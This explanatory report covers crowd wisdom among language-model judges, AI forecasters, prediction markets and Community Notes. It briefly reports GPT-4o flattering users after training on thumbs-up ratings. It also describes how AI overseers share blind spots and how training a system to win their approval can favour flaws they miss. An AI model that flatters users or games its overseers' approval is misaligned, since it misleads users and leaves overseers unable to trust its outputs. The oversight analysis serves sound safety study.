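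Taking the majority of a model's repeated answers did not consistently improve accuracy over a single answer. The change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 5.9 on reading comprehension, and from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. Single answers on that exam were right only 10% to 28% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The exam's questions were selected because leading models failed them. The result shows that repetition cannot correct a model's answer to a misleading question, but it does not show how common such questions are.

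The models predicted each other's votes accurately, but their stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, so giving confident answers more weight did not help. The surprisingly popular rule did not reliably improve accuracy either, since it needs a minority that knows both the truth and the common mistake. The paper contradicts itself on this rule. An appendix reports large gains on Humanity's Last Exam, but the results for individual models show a gain of at most five percentage points over a majority vote, or about two of the 35 questions.

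Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest treating agreement as a sign that a question needs checking. That advice suits questions chosen to mislead models but works poorly for Kohli's data, where unanimous verdicts were right far more often than split ones. With data like Kohli's, a developer with limited time would do better to check the split verdicts first.

*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reaches the same conclusion about polling. It is very probably a later version of the same work, so the two should count as one study. Jessica Chudnovsky, one of the first paper's seven authors, called the conference paper "our" paper in a July post that Stanford AI Lab (2026) shared.

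### Rules that weight the votes

A majority vote ignores differences in skill between judges. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the best rule gives a judge with accuracy x the weight

ln[x / (1 − x)].

A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and a judge with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so one 90% judge outweighs five 60% judges but not six.

Where nobody knows the judges' accuracy, a developer can try to infer it from how often they agree. If two judges err independently and have accuracies x and y, then

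(2x − 1)(2y − 1) = 2 × (rate of agreement) − 1.

Three judges give three such equations, enough to solve for all three accuracies. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But suppose the second and third judges are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time. They always agree with each other, and each agrees with the first judge 66% of the time. The same equations now imply that the copies are always right and that the first judge, whose true accuracy is 90%, is right only 66% of the time. Estimating accuracy from agreement can therefore overrate judges that share errors.

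Kohli tried three established rules for combining judges' votes. One infers each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, and it scored 70.7% on the first dataset, below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote. Weighting judges by their accuracy on items with known answers scored only 72.2%. Using weights based on the correlations between judges' errors gave inconsistent results, adding 1.4 points on RewardBench but losing 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

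Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme can make up for missing independence. Giving all the weight to the best judge is one such scheme, and on SNLI it would close 6.5 points of the 14-point gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. The comparison slightly favors this scheme because Kohli picked the best judge using the same items, but it suggests that a modest set of questions with known answers can help more than several extra judges.

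Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They weighted the votes of four models based on the pattern of agreement among them, without using any correct answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Best new rule | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the preferred chatbot answer | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
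| Predicting who will leave a maternal health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Ai and colleagues' rules for combining models' answers achieve consistent but small gains over a majority vote. One of the rules uses how often models have agreed in the past. Suppose two judges are always right and two toss coins. If both coin-tossers are wrong, the vote is tied, and the rule correctly sides with the other pair because they have agreed more often. It would side with two copies of a mediocre model for the same reason. Ai and colleagues prove that this rule does better than majority voting on average, even when questions differ in difficulty. Their proof assumes that every model does at least as well as random guessing on every question, so it does not cover misleading questions on which most models share a mistake.

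### Crowds of AI forecasters

Forecasting offers the best evidence that a crowd of models can be wise. A weak forecaster can be a useful addition if its errors differ from those of the others. Suppose one forecaster's numerical estimates are typically off by 10. Averaging them with those of an equally good forecaster whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first reduces the typical error only to

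√[(100 + 100 + 2 × 0.9 × 100) / 4] ≈ 9.7.

A worse forecaster, typically off by 12 but with errors correlated at 0.2, reduces the error to 8.5. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports a real example. The strongest general-purpose models made very similar predictions, and the hardest member to replace in the best combination was Grok 4, which ranked third by itself. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reaches the same conclusion and adds that agents are less likely to herd when they are given different pieces of evidence.

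Differences between estimates are not enough if the errors are strongly correlated. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes a crowd whose estimates are spread out from one whose errors are weakly correlated. Turning up the randomness of a single model spreads out its estimates but does not necessarily make their errors weakly correlated. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate weights and prices from photographs. The median of one answer from each model beat 68% of individual guesses, while extra randomness brought no significant benefit. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third too high, so the errors partly cancelled.

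In an early success, the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people in a forecasting tournament (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*). With so few questions, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

AI forecasters have since improved a great deal. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten AI systems competed with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions in early 2026. The professionals led by an average of 1.25 points per question, a difference that chance could explain, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. The teams may have been closer than the individuals because the professionals could see each other's forecasts, so each person's forecast may already have included much of what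 the group knew. The AI systems could not see the professionals' forecasts. A team of two AI systems beat the best one alone, teams of three to ten did about as well as the team of two, and larger teams did worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems matched people with outstanding forecasting records. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several models and has another model review their reasoning. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. On some questions, the systems also received the current price from a prediction market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten the price they were given, after he corrected for the number of comparisons.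 High scores on those questions may therefore owe much to the human traders who set the price.

Combining forecasts can also make them worse. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), 20 models and a group of people predicted how new ventures would do. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.74 with the outcomes. Pairing it with another strong model raised this to 0.77, which was not a significant gain. Every larger combination did worse than the best model alone.

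### Panels of people and models

People make more varied mistakes than models do, so a mixed panel might combine the models' accuracy with the people's variety. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) tested this with genuine headlines and altered ones with, for example, "men" and "women" swapped. Eighteen models and a group of people judged how likely each headline was to be real. The average person was right 55% of the time, the average model about 61%, and the best model 72%.

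The researchers then formed groups of eight and combined each group's answers in three ways. They took a plain average, gave each member a fixed weight, or let each member's weight differ between headlines about age, ethnicity and gender.

| Group | Plain average | Fixed weights | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random models | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Strongest models | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
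| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| People and strongest models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

Adding people to a group of random models slightly reduced accuracy when all judgments were weighted equally, but it helped once the weights reflected who was reliable on which topic. Panels of people and models also reduced a bias found in most of the models, which rated good news about white people as more believable than good news about African Americans. For genuine headlines, the gap in believability was 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale in the plain average of models and 0.04 in the best mixed panel.

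Abels and Lenaerts derived these weights from headlines already marked as genuine or altered. They tested the weights on other headlines, so the gains are not just a result of fitting the answers, but the method needs checked cases on similar topics. The evidence for combining judgments without such cases is mixed. Schoenegger and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 2 improved after seeing the median human forecast, but that averaging the human and AI forecasts worked better still. In the venture tournament, by contrast, averaging the best person with the best model reduced the correlation with the outcomes from 0.74 to 0.67.

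### When users' ratings steer a model

A chatbot's users are also a panel of judges when a developer trains the model on their ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) describes critics' objections that the model echoed users' views even when those views were false or harmful. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check, and noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

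Collecting more ratings would not have removed that preference, because averaging does not shrink an error that the raters share. A wide range of opinions among users does not help either, because people rate the answers to their own messages. Two users with opposite views can both reward the model for agreeing with them, so the preference for agreement remains even when their views cancel out. It is unclear from OpenAI's account how much of the flattery came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

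### What agreement among AI overseers is worth

Suppose 10% of an AI system's outputs contain a serious flaw. Each AI overseer approves every sound output but misses 10% of the flawed ones. About 1 in 90 of the outputs that one overseer approves is flawed. If three overseers miss flaws independently, about 1 in 9,000 of the outputs they all approve is flawed.

Now suppose that half of each overseer's misses are flaws that no model notices, and the other half are independent. Approval by all three then leaves about 1 flawed output in 180. A thousand overseers would do no better, because none of them can detect the remaining flaws. If people or software then applied a check that caught 80% of these flaws, about 1 approved output in 900 would be flawed. The check is less sensitive than any single overseer, but it helps more than adding 997 overseers because it catches flaws that they all miss.

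An outside check has limits of its own. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* considers models that keep trying until an answer passes a test, and shows that wrong answers which pass by mistake put a ceiling on accuracy. If a model is right 20% of the time, and the test passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the share of passing answers that are right is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 83%,

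however many attempts the model makes. For a model that is right only 2% of the time, the share is 29%.

People can test how reliable the overseers' agreement is by checking a small random sample of the outputs that every overseer approved. If they check 300 and find no flaws, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such outputs have flaws they would recognise. The estimate stops being reliable if the system starts to produce different kinds of output, or if developers train it to win the overseers' approval, since that training can favour flaws the overseers miss.

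## Prediction markets: what paying for accuracy does to shared error

Traders in a prediction market bet on future events, and those who are wrong pay those who are right. Unlike a judge on a panel, a trader therefore loses money by making the same mistake as the others, and anyone who notices a shared error has a reason to bet against it.

### How a price becomes a forecast

Suppose that during the power cut an exchange offers a contract that pays $1 if the power returns before midnight and nothing otherwise. The latest price is 60 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% buys 100 contracts for $60. They gain $40 if the power returns in time and lose $60 if it doesn't, so by their own estimate they can expect a profit of

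0.7 × $40 − 0.3 × $60 = $10.

When a contract costs 60 cents, someone who thinks the chance is only 50% can expect to profit from the opposite bet, which costs 40 cents. Optimists push the price up and pessimists push it down until the two sides balance. People read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

A trader who agrees with the price has nothing to gain from a bet at that price. A thousand people who believe the price therefore don't move it, whereas a poll would count a thousand copied posts as a thousand opinions. *Prediction Without Markets* adds that people stake more when they are more confident, and that overconfident people lose money over time. Either a few well-informed traders or many traders who each hold one piece of the evidence can set the price.

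People in an opinion poll say how they would vote today, while traders in an election market predict how everyone will vote on election day, as Berg, Nelson and Rietz explain in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (2008). So the traders don't have to resemble the voters. In one presidential market run by the University of Iowa in 2000, about 20% of traders lived in Iowa, which had 1% of the US population, and 75% of the active traders were men.

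### Whose belief the price measures

The economist Charles Manski objected that a price need not equal the traders' average belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumes that traders bet their whole budget on whichever side looks profitable. At 60 cents, a buyer with $60 gets 100 contracts, while someone on the other side gets 150 for the same money. Every contract needs a trader on each side, so the market balances only if there are three buyers for every two sellers. The price then reveals that 60% of traders put the chance above 60%, but not how far above. In general, if the price is p, the average belief can lie anywhere between

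p² and 2p − p²,

which is 36% to 84% for a price of 60 cents. The lower limit applies if 40% of traders think the event impossible and the rest put its chance barely above 60%. For a price of 95 cents the range is much narrower, from about 90% to nearly 100%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that most people would not bet everything they have on a small perceived advantage. In their main model, a trader with wealth y who puts the chance at q buys

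y(q − p) / [p(1 − p)]

contracts, with a negative number meaning a bet on the other side. The stake grows with the distance between the trader's belief and the price. The price at which these bets balance is exactly the average belief, weighted by wealth. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried other attitudes to risk, with beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average. Manski's assumption produced the largest gaps.

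Both sides of this debate ask whether the price faithfully reports what traders believe. Whether those beliefs are true is a separate matter, and the model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz can also show what happens when most traders share an error. Suppose an exchange takes bets on whether the town's power failed before 8:30, and the power company's log will settle them. A thousand residents have read the mistaken news report. They have $10 each and put the chance at 10%. One engineer, who has seen the log, has $1,000 and is 99% sure. The price is

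(10,000 × 0.10 + 1,000 × 0.99) / 11,000 ≈ 0.18.

The engineer has far more weight than one vote in 1,001, but the price is still badly wrong. After the exchange settles the bets, the engineer has about $5,470 and each resident has about $5.50. If the same people make the same mistake about a second outage, the price rises to 54 cents, and for a third outage it rises to 91 cents. Payment can correct a shared error in this way only if the questions keep getting settled and someone with money doesn't share the error. If the engineer had also relied on the news report, the price would have stayed at 10 cents.

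### The record against polls and combined forecasts

The University of Iowa has run election markets since 1988. In its vote-share markets, a contract pays 52 cents if the candidate wins 52% of the vote. Berg and colleagues compared prices with 964 national polls from five presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time, with an average error of 1.82 percentage points, compared with 3.37 for the polls. More than 100 days before the election, the average error was 2.65 points for the market and 4.49 for the polls. Polls often jumped during party conventions and fell back afterwards, but prices did not swing as strongly.

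In *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, Erikson and Wlezien (2008) argued that this comparison is unfair because a poll measures opinion on the day and early leads tend to fade. They used polls since 1952 to estimate how much of a lead usually survives, relying only on earlier elections for each forecast. Less than 40% of a lead survives from about 200 days before an election, so a candidate polling at 60% then should expect about 54%, before adjusting for which party holds the presidency. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.13 points, compared with 4.46 for the unadjusted polls and 2.41 for the market. Averaging a week of forecasts reduced the error to 1.7.

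The difference was larger in markets that paid $1 for picking the winner. On 87% of days, the probabilities that Erikson and Wlezien derived from polls were closer to the outcome than the market prices were, mainly because traders overestimated the underdog's chances. Someone who bought one contract a day on the candidate the market undervalued would have made a 15% profit. In theory, traders should have exploited this opportunity until it disappeared. The exchange's $500 limit on each account may be one reason they did not, since it restricts how much a well-informed trader can correct the price.

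The two studies are compatible. Berg and colleagues chose unadjusted polls because many forecasting problems lack the long history needed to calculate an adjustment, and markets may be most useful for those problems. Both studies also provide less evidence than their hundreds of daily comparisons suggest. The comparisons come from only four or five elections, and traders who overrate a candidate in June often still do in July.

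*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a better-controlled comparison, in which people were randomly assigned to a method. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 world events over two seasons. Some traded in a market that ranked them by earnings. Others stated probabilities, alone or in teams of up to 15 people (Penn Today, *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*), and received accuracy scores. The market beat the plain average of the stated probabilities in both seasons. But the teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence.

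Pavel Atanasov, one of the researchers, puts the reduction in error at 10% to 20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. He argues that a record of about twenty questions is enough to identify better forecasters, whereas in a market they gain influence only as they accumulate money. Traders also have to judge when they know more than others, and people who called themselves experts were not reliably more accurate. The experiment shows that much of a market's advantage over a plain average comes from how it weights opinions, and that a statistician can use past scores to weight them at least as well. It does not show whether thousands of traders with large sums at stake would have done better.

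### What 70 cents has meant on Kalshi and Polymarket

The largest markets have since moved to commercial exchanges. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration with 353 million trades on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, up to the end of 2025. For each topic and each length of time before a contract closed, Le estimated the exponent b that best turns the odds implied by the price into the odds observed:

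actual odds = (odds implied by the price)ᵇ.

This is the extremizing formula again, with an added correction for any general lean towards yes or no. If b is 1, you can read a price directly as a probability. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before closing, b was 1.83. A price of 70 cents then means odds of (0.7/0.3)^1.83, about 4.7 to 1, or roughly 83%. The table applies Le's exponents for Kalshi to the same price at other times and for other topics, ignoring the correction for a general lean.

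| Chance implied by a price of 70 cents | Last hour | 12–24 hours before | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 64% | 68% | 73% | 76% |

Political prices were too close to 50% on Polymarket as well. With the same exponent of 1.83, a 10-cent price corresponds to a chance of about 2%, so traders overpaid for unlikely political outcomes, as Erikson and Wlezien had found in the Iowa market two decades earlier. Weather prices, by contrast, were too extreme shortly before closing. Le estimates that about half of the variation between exponents is noise, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single exponent.

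Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million Kalshi trades on who would win sports matches. Prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but much less so near its end. Traders also overpaid for contracts that pay only if several teams all win, and the markup grew with the number of matches. If two teams in unrelated matches each trade at 50 cents, a contract on both should cost 25 cents, the product of the two prices, but traders paid more than this calculation implies.

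The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a prominent test. According to R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026), Kalshi and Polymarket each reported that the market's favourite won 98% of races. As that title suggests, the figure may mostly reflect how few races were close. Judging calibration also requires the prices. If favourites traded at 98 cents on average, the prices were about right, but if they traded at 85 cents, traders were far too cautious. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) found that markets largely did better than late polls at picking the winner in several key races.

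A statistical analysis by the New York Times made the fairer comparison, between prediction markets and forecasts that turn polls and other indicators into odds. As quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), it found that markets did no better than these forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better close to Election Day, when the polls and forecasts were out of date. This suggests that the markets' main advantage was fast updating.

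Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) reports that, before the midterms, the Wall Street Journal pointed to big surprises for election markets in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. These upsets are a reminder that traders can all be surprised together. A few upsets don't show that prices are unreliable, though, because an outcome priced at 20 cents should happen one time in five.

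One reason is that traders read the same polls. In September, Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, looked to the markets for a check on polls that favoured the Democrats. The prices broadly agreed with the polls but seemed to add little information. If traders get their beliefs from polls, that agreement is not independent confirmation. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, report that US betting markets predicted presidential elections far better before opinion polling existed than after it. Perhaps traders had more reason to gather their own evidence when there were no polls, although elections and betting have changed in many other ways since then.

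### Thin markets and deliberate pushes

Many contracts attract few traders. The median Kalshi contract in Le's data had 47 trades. With so little money to trade against, one person can move the price, whether they are informed, mistaken or trying to mislead.

The cost of pushing a price is easiest to calculate where software sells the contracts. On Manifold, a site that uses its own currency, the software holds a stock of yes and no contracts and commonly sets prices so that the product of the two stocks stays constant. Suppose it holds 1,000 of each, which makes the price 50 cents, and treat one unit of currency as a dollar. Someone who spends $1,000 on yes contracts gets 1,500 of them and raises the price to 80 cents. If the true chance is 50%, those contracts are worth $750 on average, so the buyer can expect to lose $250 by sending the false signal. Raising the price to only 55 cents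 takes about $106, and the buyer can expect to get most of it back. With ten times the stock, the stakes and expected losses for the same price changes are ten times as large.

Other traders then have a reason to push the price back. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports an experiment on whether they do, in which the researchers moved prices at random in 817 Manifold markets on subjects such as elections, wars and AI. They raised the price by five percentage points in some markets, lowered it by five in others and left the rest alone, skipping any market where this would have cost more than about $2. The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at ten points and was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

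Traders undid more of the push where they had other information. In the first week they reversed 47% of it if the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question and 23% otherwise, although chance could explain the gap. They reversed 33% in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the others. A smaller follow-up, in markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results, and each push cost about $16 on average.

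Earlier attempts to manipulate prices mostly failed. *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices* (University of Iowa, 2013) describes how two researchers tried to move the Iowa market on the 2000 presidential election but had no lasting effect. Colin Camerer placed experimental bets on horse races and cancelled them before the start, and they had no visible effect after about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the price changes they caused lasted because they were small enough to look plausible. Their markets had only 27 traders on average, so the result is more of a warning about obscure contracts than about a presidential election with billions of dollars at stake.

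A large bet can also be honest, but Le found no sign that big political trades come from people who know more, although in standard theory they tend to. On Kalshi, the prices of political trades of more than 100 contracts were even further from the right odds than those of single-contract trades (an exponent of 1.74 against 1.19), while on Polymarket the difference was not reliable. A price jump after one huge purchase is therefore little reason to assume that the buyer is well informed.

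### AI systems that read prices, and AI systems that trade

An AI that summarises opinion on a coming event can look up the prediction market price, and often should. But a news article that quotes the price, a post that repeats the article and a forecast from another AI that saw the price are all copies of one source. The AI also needs to know what the contract is about, when it closes and how many people trade it. If a political contract trades at 70 cents a few days before closing, the AI should give a probability near 83%. It should also check how the price was reached when a contract has only a dozen traders.

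Developers also use prices to train and test forecasting systems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats prices as the best available stand-in for the unknown true probabilities where it does not use actual outcomes. Prices are attractive because each one carries more information than a single yes-or-no outcome, but a model that learns to match them also learns their biases. If the model predicts 70% when the true chance is 83%, its expected Brier score is worse by 0.13², or about 0.017. Enough data on actual outcomes would correct this error, whereas more price data of the same kind would not.

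Dominus found that no forecaster on ForecastBench reliably beat the market price it was given, which is what one would expect if the forecasters copied the price with small changes. To find out whether an AI adds anything to a price it has seen, we need to look at cases where it disagrees with the market. For example, an AI might give a 65% chance to each of 100 unrelated contracts priced at 50 cents. If about 65 of them pay out, its estimates contained information that the prices lacked, but if only about 50 do, its changes were noise.

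An AI that trades can affect the price as well as read it. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of eleven traders in which an outsider pushed the price up by five points. Traders with fixed beliefs reversed about 40% of the push. Traders who moved their beliefs towards the price reversed less, and those who adopted the price as their belief reversed none of it. AI traders that treat the price as strong evidence could therefore preserve an error even if they never bet in its favour. Automated trading does not guarantee correction either, because programs that look for mispriced contracts already did much of the trading on Manifold during the experiment.

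If many AI traders use similar models, they may also bring a shared error of their own. Suppose that such traders have been right more often than people and so have come to hold 80% of the money. On a question that misleads the model, they put the chance at 10% while everyone else puts it at 70%. The wealth-weighted price is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.22.

The AI traders will lose money if the event happens, but only after people have relied on the price. Their error had so much weight because they had been successful in the past. This is a calculation from Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model. How similar AI traders' errors are in real markets would have to be measured.

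### Questions that no event settles

A market's ability to correct itself depends on the final payment, and therefore on who decides the outcome. Suppose the local news site, instead of the power company's log, settles the contract on whether the power failed before 8:30. The engineer is still sure that it failed at 8:10, but thinks there is a 90% chance that the site will stand by its report of 8:40. A "yes" contract is then worth only 10 cents to the engineer, who has no reason to correct the price. The traders are now forecasting what the site will report, and they are paid for matching its error.

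Disputes over wording have a similar effect, because traders must then guess how the exchange will interpret its own rules. On Manifold, users create most of the markets and decide the outcomes of the ones they create. On Kalshi, 99.5% of weather contracts past their closing date had a definite yes-or-no outcome, compared with 94.1% of political ones. Le's calibration figures have to leave out the rest, so they describe how well prices work only when the outcome is clear.

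Markets therefore work best for questions that recur often enough for mistaken traders to lose influence and that an independent record will answer soon, such as whether a candidate wins or a temperature passes a threshold. People have less reason to bet on distant questions. At 4% interest, $1 in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so even someone certain of the outcome would pay no more than 68 cents for a contract that pays $1 then, unless the exchange paid interest on the stake.

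Many questions that people ask an AI are ones no event can settle, such as whether a tariff is fair or whether a summary properly represents a town's opinion. An exchange could offer a contract on whether prices rise by more than 3% after the tariff, but the answer would inform only part of the argument about fairness.

Oversight of AI systems lies in between, because someone could check a sample of the work. An exchange might take bets on whether each output contains a serious flaw, have auditors examine one output in twenty, and refund the bets on the rest. A trader who expects to make 10 cents on an audited output would then expect only half a cent per bet, so studying each output carefully might not pay. Traders would also be betting on the auditors' verdict, so they would lose nothing by missing a flaw that the auditors always overlook.

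## Crowd fact-checking, by people and by AI

Exchanges don't offer contracts on most false claims on social media, so nobody loses money by believing them. Platforms increasingly ask their own users to check these claims, which only makes sense if ordinary people can tell true news from false.

In 2021, Jennifer Allen and colleagues tested crowd fact-checking on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans rated articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. The average rating of a small crowd, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, agreed with the professionals' average about as well as one professional agreed with another.

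The professionals did not agree especially closely, with an average correlation of 0.62. The comparison also favours the crowd a little, because the average of three people is a steadier target than one person's rating. A fourth professional who agreed equally well with each of the three would have had a correlation with their average of

0.62 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3] ≈ 0.72.

It is still an impressive result for people who had read so little of each article.

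William Godel and colleagues got a less encouraging result the same year when they had ordinary people and professionals judge 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. The professionals identified false stories better than the crowd did, whether the researchers combined the crowd's answers with simple voting rules or with machine-learning models. The crowd did best when the researchers counted only people who knew a lot about politics.

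The age of the stories probably explains much of the difference. When a story is a day old, there may be no official record to consult and no correction from another outlet, so readers go by whether it sounds plausible and suits their side. Balancing the crowd cancels the partisan part of the error, but a false story that sounds plausible to everyone still misleads both sides. The two studies also chose their stories and measured success differently, and neither had people judge the same stories early and late, so they don't prove that age was the cause.

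### How X's algorithm looks for agreement

The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, so its scoring rule is a bridging algorithm. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain how the algorithm breaks down each rating:

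rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The algorithm searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. It isn't given anyone's politics, but the viewpoints it finds for raters closely match the divide between left and right. X shows a note if its quality is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

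Suppose someone posts that the town's left-wing council deliberately cut the power at 8:10. The time is right but the accusation is false. Ten raters on the left have a viewpoint of −0.8 and ninety on the right have +0.8. The general level is 0.3, and no rater is unusually lenient or strict. Four people propose notes.

| Proposed note | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Plain average | Quality | Viewpoint | Shown? |
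|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The company's log shows that a transformer blew" (true) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |
| "The council has lied about this for years" (false) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| "Council staff have no access to the switches" (true) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | −0.50 | No |
| "The power failed at 8:40, not 8:10" (false) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |

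For the note that accuses the council of lying, the two sides' ratings give

1.0 = 0.3 + quality + 0.8 × viewpoint

0.2 = 0.3 + quality − 0.8 × viewpoint,

so its quality is 0.30 and its viewpoint is 0.50. It has the highest plain average only because most of the raters are on the right, and the algorithm correctly keeps it off the post. But the true note about the switches gets the same quality score, because the algorithm cannot tell a partisan smear from a fact that one side refuses to accept. The note that gives the time as 8:40 passes because both sides read the local news site's mistaken report. Bridging removes errors that divide the two sides, but any error they share counts as quality. The algorithm also has only one viewpoint scale, so it can miss errors that divide people in some other way, for instance by age.

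If nobody on the left sees the note about lying, the ratings alone cannot separate its quality from its viewpoint. The algorithm penalises high scores for quality five times as heavily as extreme scores for viewpoint, so it attributes most of the support to viewpoint and gives the note a quality score of only about 0.17. It scores a good note the same way if only one side sees it.

The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that it works as though every note began with about nine ratings that count as zero quality. If a note has k real ratings, and they exceed what the other terms predict by an average of r, its quality score is roughly

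r × k / (k + 9).

The note about the transformer, with r = 0.6, therefore needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note with r = 0.5 needs 36. A favourable rating can even lower a note's score. If a lenient rater was expected to give 0.7 and gives 1, the rating adds only 0.3 to the total, which can bring a note just above 0.40 back below it.

### Wrong notes and missing notes

A fact-checking system can fail by publishing a wrong correction or by leaving a false post uncorrected. The evidence on wrong corrections is fairly good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues all work on Community Notes at X's parent company, but other researchers did the accuracy study. Vaccines are a favourable subject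 because they have plenty of authoritative sources, so the figure may not hold for breaking news.

Other research finds that notes and professional fact-checkers agree far more often than they disagree. But notes often cite professional fact-checks, so some of the agreement comes from notes repeating what fact-checkers said. This makes it weaker evidence that the notes are accurate.

A wrong note can also do damage even if the algorithm never approves it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was recent. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

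Missing notes are a much bigger problem. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X showed 8.3% of proposed notes, according to Truong and colleagues. In October 2026, NewsGuard reported that 93.1% of the false posts it had tracked about the US midterm elections had no note. Only 13 posts had one, according to the Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), which implies a sample of about 188. The website that hosts NewsGuard's *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* advertises paid misinformation monitoring, so the company has a commercial interest in free alternatives failing. The news agency AFP, which wrote the Straits Times article, does fact-checking for Meta.

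Fortune (2024) reported a similar study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 209 of 283 misleading election posts (74%) showed no accurate note. The two groups chose their posts separately, so the higher figure for 2026 does not show that X got worse.

Neither percentage explains why the notes were missing. Perhaps nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, or the raters disagreed. In June, *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examined a case in which disagreement was the main obstacle. Posts with about 25 million views in total spread the claim that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's feed had added other candidates' votes a minute before it added Pratt's, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. Pratt had in fact received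 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. Volunteers and AI systems proposed 60 notes on 29 of the posts, and 51 of those notes were accurate. X showed none of them, although they had plenty of ratings.

DiResta, who researches online rumours and supports Community Notes in principle, concludes that one side can veto a basic fact. In the worked example, the note about the switches fails in the same way. The algorithm also withheld eight notes defending the rumour, so it left the posts uncorrected but did not add to the error.

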